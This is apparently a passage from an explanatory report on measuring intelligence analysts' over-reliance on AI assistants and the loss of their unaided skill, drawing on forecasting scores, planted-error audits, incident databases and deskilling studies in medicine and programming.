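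The procedure may also make the analysts look better than they are. Writing down a judgement first can make people rely less on advice, so if analysts won't do this in daily work, a second group should use the assistant in the usual way on the same cases. People also sometimes correct themselves just by looking again. Asking for a second judgement on some cases without showing any advice would show how often that happens.

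Long conversations with an assistant are harder to score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the usual measures fail with language models, because a person may reject a model's conclusion but keep its framing and some of its facts. They suggest tracking how much of the model's text survives in the final draft and whether people check sources. They would also count as over-reliance any case where someone relies on a model and does not achieve the desired outcome. That definition would mislead an intelligence service, because a sound forecast can still turn out wrong. A supervisor could instead split drafts into separate claims and score each one before and after the conversation.

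### Cases that are hard to test

Some forecasts take years to resolve, so the supervisor can test the team on old episodes, supplying only the documents that existed at the time. However, the assistant may know the outcome from its training, and a veteran analyst may remember it. Episodes from after the model's training period are safer, provided the assistant can't look up the answer on the web during the test. The supervisor can also compare the assistant's scores on old public cases with its scores on new or secret ones of similar difficulty. If it scores 90 percent on the old cases and 75 percent on the others, memory probably explains some of the gap, and 75 percent is the better guide to how it will do on future cases.

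Other questions, such as why a government closed an area of sea, never get an agreed answer. Two specialists can grade the sourcing and reasoning of reports on these questions without knowing which reports had AI help. If the specialists often disagree, their grades are too unreliable to show a modest benefit from the assistant.

If one case in 1,000 is a disaster, a random sample of 200 cases has only an 18 percent chance of including one. The supervisor therefore has to construct disaster cases for the test, perhaps by altering the records of a real exercise to include preparations for an attack. These cases test whether the team recognises the warning signs that the test's designers thought of, but they don't measure how often the team would miss a real attack.

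An assistant that ranks reports for analysts to read needs a different measure. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, built a mathematical model of such systems for RAND and found that their value depends on how people use them as well as on the software. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incoming reports matter. One assistant puts 15 of those 20 in its top 50 and 16 in its top 200, while another puts 10 in its top 50 and 19 in its top 200. The first is better for an analyst with time for 50 reports, and the second is better for a team that can read 200. Ish and colleagues therefore advise agencies to settle on a measure before they build the system.

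### Scoring probabilities

Analysts often give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and a forecast of 70 percent is neither right nor wrong on its own. The usual solution is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 75 percent scores about 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

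Analysts get the best expected score under the formula by reporting the probability they believe. If an analyst believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 percent to sound decisive, it worsens to 0.25.

A good forecaster also has to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 percent of episodes end in a missile test. An analyst who says 30 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but her forecasts don't help the minister tell one episode from another. A colleague who says 50 percent for half the episodes and 10 percent for the other half, and is right about both groups, is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.17.

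Probabilities also show how far advice moved someone. If the analyst starts at 50 percent, the assistant estimates 80 and she ends at 65, she has moved half the way to the assistant's estimate. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice. One case can't show whether half was the right amount, but over many cases the supervisor can compare the Brier scores of her estimates before and after the advice.

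### Planting errors in live work

Analysts may behave differently in a test than during ordinary work. A supervisor can measure their ordinary behaviour by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Planted errors also help to keep reviewers alert.

The supervisor can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 24 planted errors, or 75 percent, and find 30 real ones in the same drafts. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the drafts contained about 30 / 0.75 = 40 of them, and about ten remain. Planted errors that are too easy to spot, such as a launch date in the wrong century, will make reviewers look better than they are and the estimate too low. The supervisor should copy mistakes the assistant has actually made, and include omissions by removing a relevant document from the assistant's summary.

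Analysts should know that the agency plants errors to test them, but not when, and should learn the result straight away. Urgent warnings should never contain a planted error. Planting too many errors could make analysts reject good advice, so the supervisor needs to keep measuring how often they accept valid corrections.

### Repeating the test

An agency should repeat the three-way test whenever it updates the assistant, and perhaps twice a year even if it doesn't. Ish and colleagues recommend re-evaluating systems regularly because the world keeps changing after they go into use. People also change with practice, as participants in the Google DeepMind study did.

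Each round of testing needs some new cases, because analysts remember the old ones. Small changes in score between rounds mean little. If the team scores 158 on one set of 200 cases and 150 on a new set, luck could easily explain the drop. Luck alone would be unlikely to cause a drop of about 16 or more.

### What a count of incidents can show

Public records offer a much rougher measure of over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged harms and near misses. The models unanimously classified 147 incidents, or 11 percent, as involving people relying on AI without adequate checking.

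One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. According to the paper, 50 of the 100 came from the over-reliance group, but its results imply that only 37 did. Based on those results, the researcher confirmed 26 of the 37 and found over-reliance in 11 of the other 63. If the same proportions held across the database, the total would be about 310 instead of 147, though this is a rough estimate based on one person's labels. Requiring all three models to agree may therefore have excluded more genuine cases than the number of false ones it let in.

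Even an accurate count of incidents would show only that over-reliance causes real harm and where people have noticed it. It can't show how often people over-rely on AI, because nobody knows how many times they used AI without an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that the database is limited to public reports and voluntary submissions. A misdated notice in a secret intelligence report doesn't make the news the way a court brief citing six invented cases does.

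Incident totals also vary between databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the same database at a later date and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because so many incidents go unreported, the paper treats even a database that overcounts some of them as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. An agency can get a more useful figure by logging its own incidents and its total number of AI-assisted reports, then calculating the error rate. For example, twenty over-reliance errors in 10,000 reports is a lower rate than ten in 1,000.

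### Doctors who lost some skill, and doctors who did not

Analysts can catch an assistant's errors only if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that people lose this ability comes from doctors who search live video of the bowel for abnormal growths, a task somewhat like imagery analysis. Four Polish centres introduced software that detects possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that 19 doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

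The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors were all experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The higher share of men in the later group can't explain it, because men have more adenomas. Zhou is more concerned that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking or make clear how patients ended up in the group examined without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation, and its search found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

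A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of detection software. The trial measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After |
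|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results afterwards differed significantly from where they started.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring for a planned return to manual work, but less so for a sudden outage, because analysts, like the Polish doctors, would have been using AI regularly.

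The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

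Junior analysts may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

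The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to supervise an assistant. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors of their own, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out how to fix them.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

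| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

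These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The experiment covered one library and about an hour of work, and most participants had been programming for at least seven years. It measured how well people learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had.

Larger experiments had similar results. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu (2026) found that AI help improved results at first, but people then did worse without it and gave up more often (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent.

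However, the same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved substantially. The subjects were very different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an assistant may do less harm to learning if the learner still does the task.

A supervisor shouldn't judge juniors by their AI-assisted work. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance with AI overstated what they could do later without it. Those who had asked for help went on to solve 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of that difference may have existed from the start, since weaker solvers had more reason to ask.

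### Evidence closer to analysts' work

In the experiment closest to an analyst's job, 67 people judged over a month whether headlines with pictures were real or fake news (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). In each session they judged some items, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they had the AI, but by the fourth week their accuracy on the new items they judged alone had fallen by 15.3 percent from its starting level.

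This looks like lost skill, but people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI, did not change significantly. Perhaps the conversations temporarily left them tired or less willing to think for themselves. Boredom could also explain the decline, since all the participants used the AI. Each unaided check included only four new items. The researchers had also removed the items that the AI got wrong, so participants had little reason to practise doubting it.

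Nobody appears to have published before-and-after measurements of unaided skill among working intelligence or security analysts. The evidence from security centres is opinion. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, practitioners from 17 organisations said their worries had shifted from false alarms to attacks that people would miss by relying too much on a language model. The interviewers had listed over-reliance among five risks to discuss, which probably made it more prominent. The practitioners also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the technology.

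### Which skills are worth keeping

Assistants are taking over much of the sorting, translating and source-tracing that junior analysts have traditionally learned from. If juniors stop doing this work, in ten years an agency may have no senior analysts who can tell when the assistant is wrong. Tests run today would not detect this problem, because today's senior analysts trained without AI.

Practice takes time, and some skills are no longer worth practising. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and can take over broad abilities such as critical reasoning. A junior analyst may learn little from sorting her thousandth shipping notice. She might learn more from an hour on twenty past cases with known outcomes, which an assistant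 could help prepare.

An agency can decide skill by skill. For a team that covers missile programmes, the choices might look like this.

| Skill | Who should keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting citations | Nobody in particular | Software does it well and mistakes are easy to fix |
| Translating routine notices | A few linguists | Somebody has to check names and dates |
| Noticing that several stories share one source | Every analyst | She can't judge the assistant's weighing of evidence without it |
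| Finding launchers in raw images | Enough imagery analysts to cover an outage | The software may fail, or miss a new type of launcher |

The three-way test can inform these choices. The 20 cases that only the analysts got right measure what their skill adds to the assistant's. If a better assistant cuts that number to two or three, the analysts' skill is of little use as a check, though the agency may still need it during outages or to explain a judgement. If the number falls while the assistant performs as before on equally hard cases, the analysts are probably getting worse.

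The team's score may not show this decline. In the example, analysts who always follow the assistant score 160 even if they have forgotten everything they knew.

### Practising without the assistant

Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, advise the US Air Force to plan against the loss of analysts' skills, possibly with special training datasets. One simple plan is for each analyst to work through a few cases a month without the assistant, from the first search to the written judgement, and then learn the answer. Juniors could do this more often. On ordinary work, they could make their own attempt before asking the assistant to criticise it.

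The agency has to make sure that analysts don't use AI during unaided practice. In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Analysts under deadline pressure may be no more disciplined, so they should practise on machines with no assistant installed.

To find out whether unaided practice works, the agency should measure analysts' unaided accuracy before it introduces the assistant and every six months afterwards. It could randomly assign half the analysts to unaided practice and have the other half spend the same time on similar cases with the assistant. Both groups would then take the same unaided test on fresh cases. If the analysts assigned to unaided practice do no better after a year, the practice is a waste of time or needs to change.

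Small teams will struggle to detect lost skill. If 20 analysts each judge 50 cases, two rounds of testing could usually detect a fall of about six percentage points, the size of the Polish one, assuming independent judgements. Real tests are less sensitive, because an analyst who misreads one notice may misread the next for the same reason. Agencies with few analysts in a field would do better to pool their results with other agencies.

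The supervisor should read the unaided scores alongside the self-reliance rate. If analysts still do well alone but have started to give up right answers when the assistant disagrees, they still have the skill but no longer trust it. More unaided practice is unlikely to help, so the supervisor should look at what the screen shows them and how much time they have to check.
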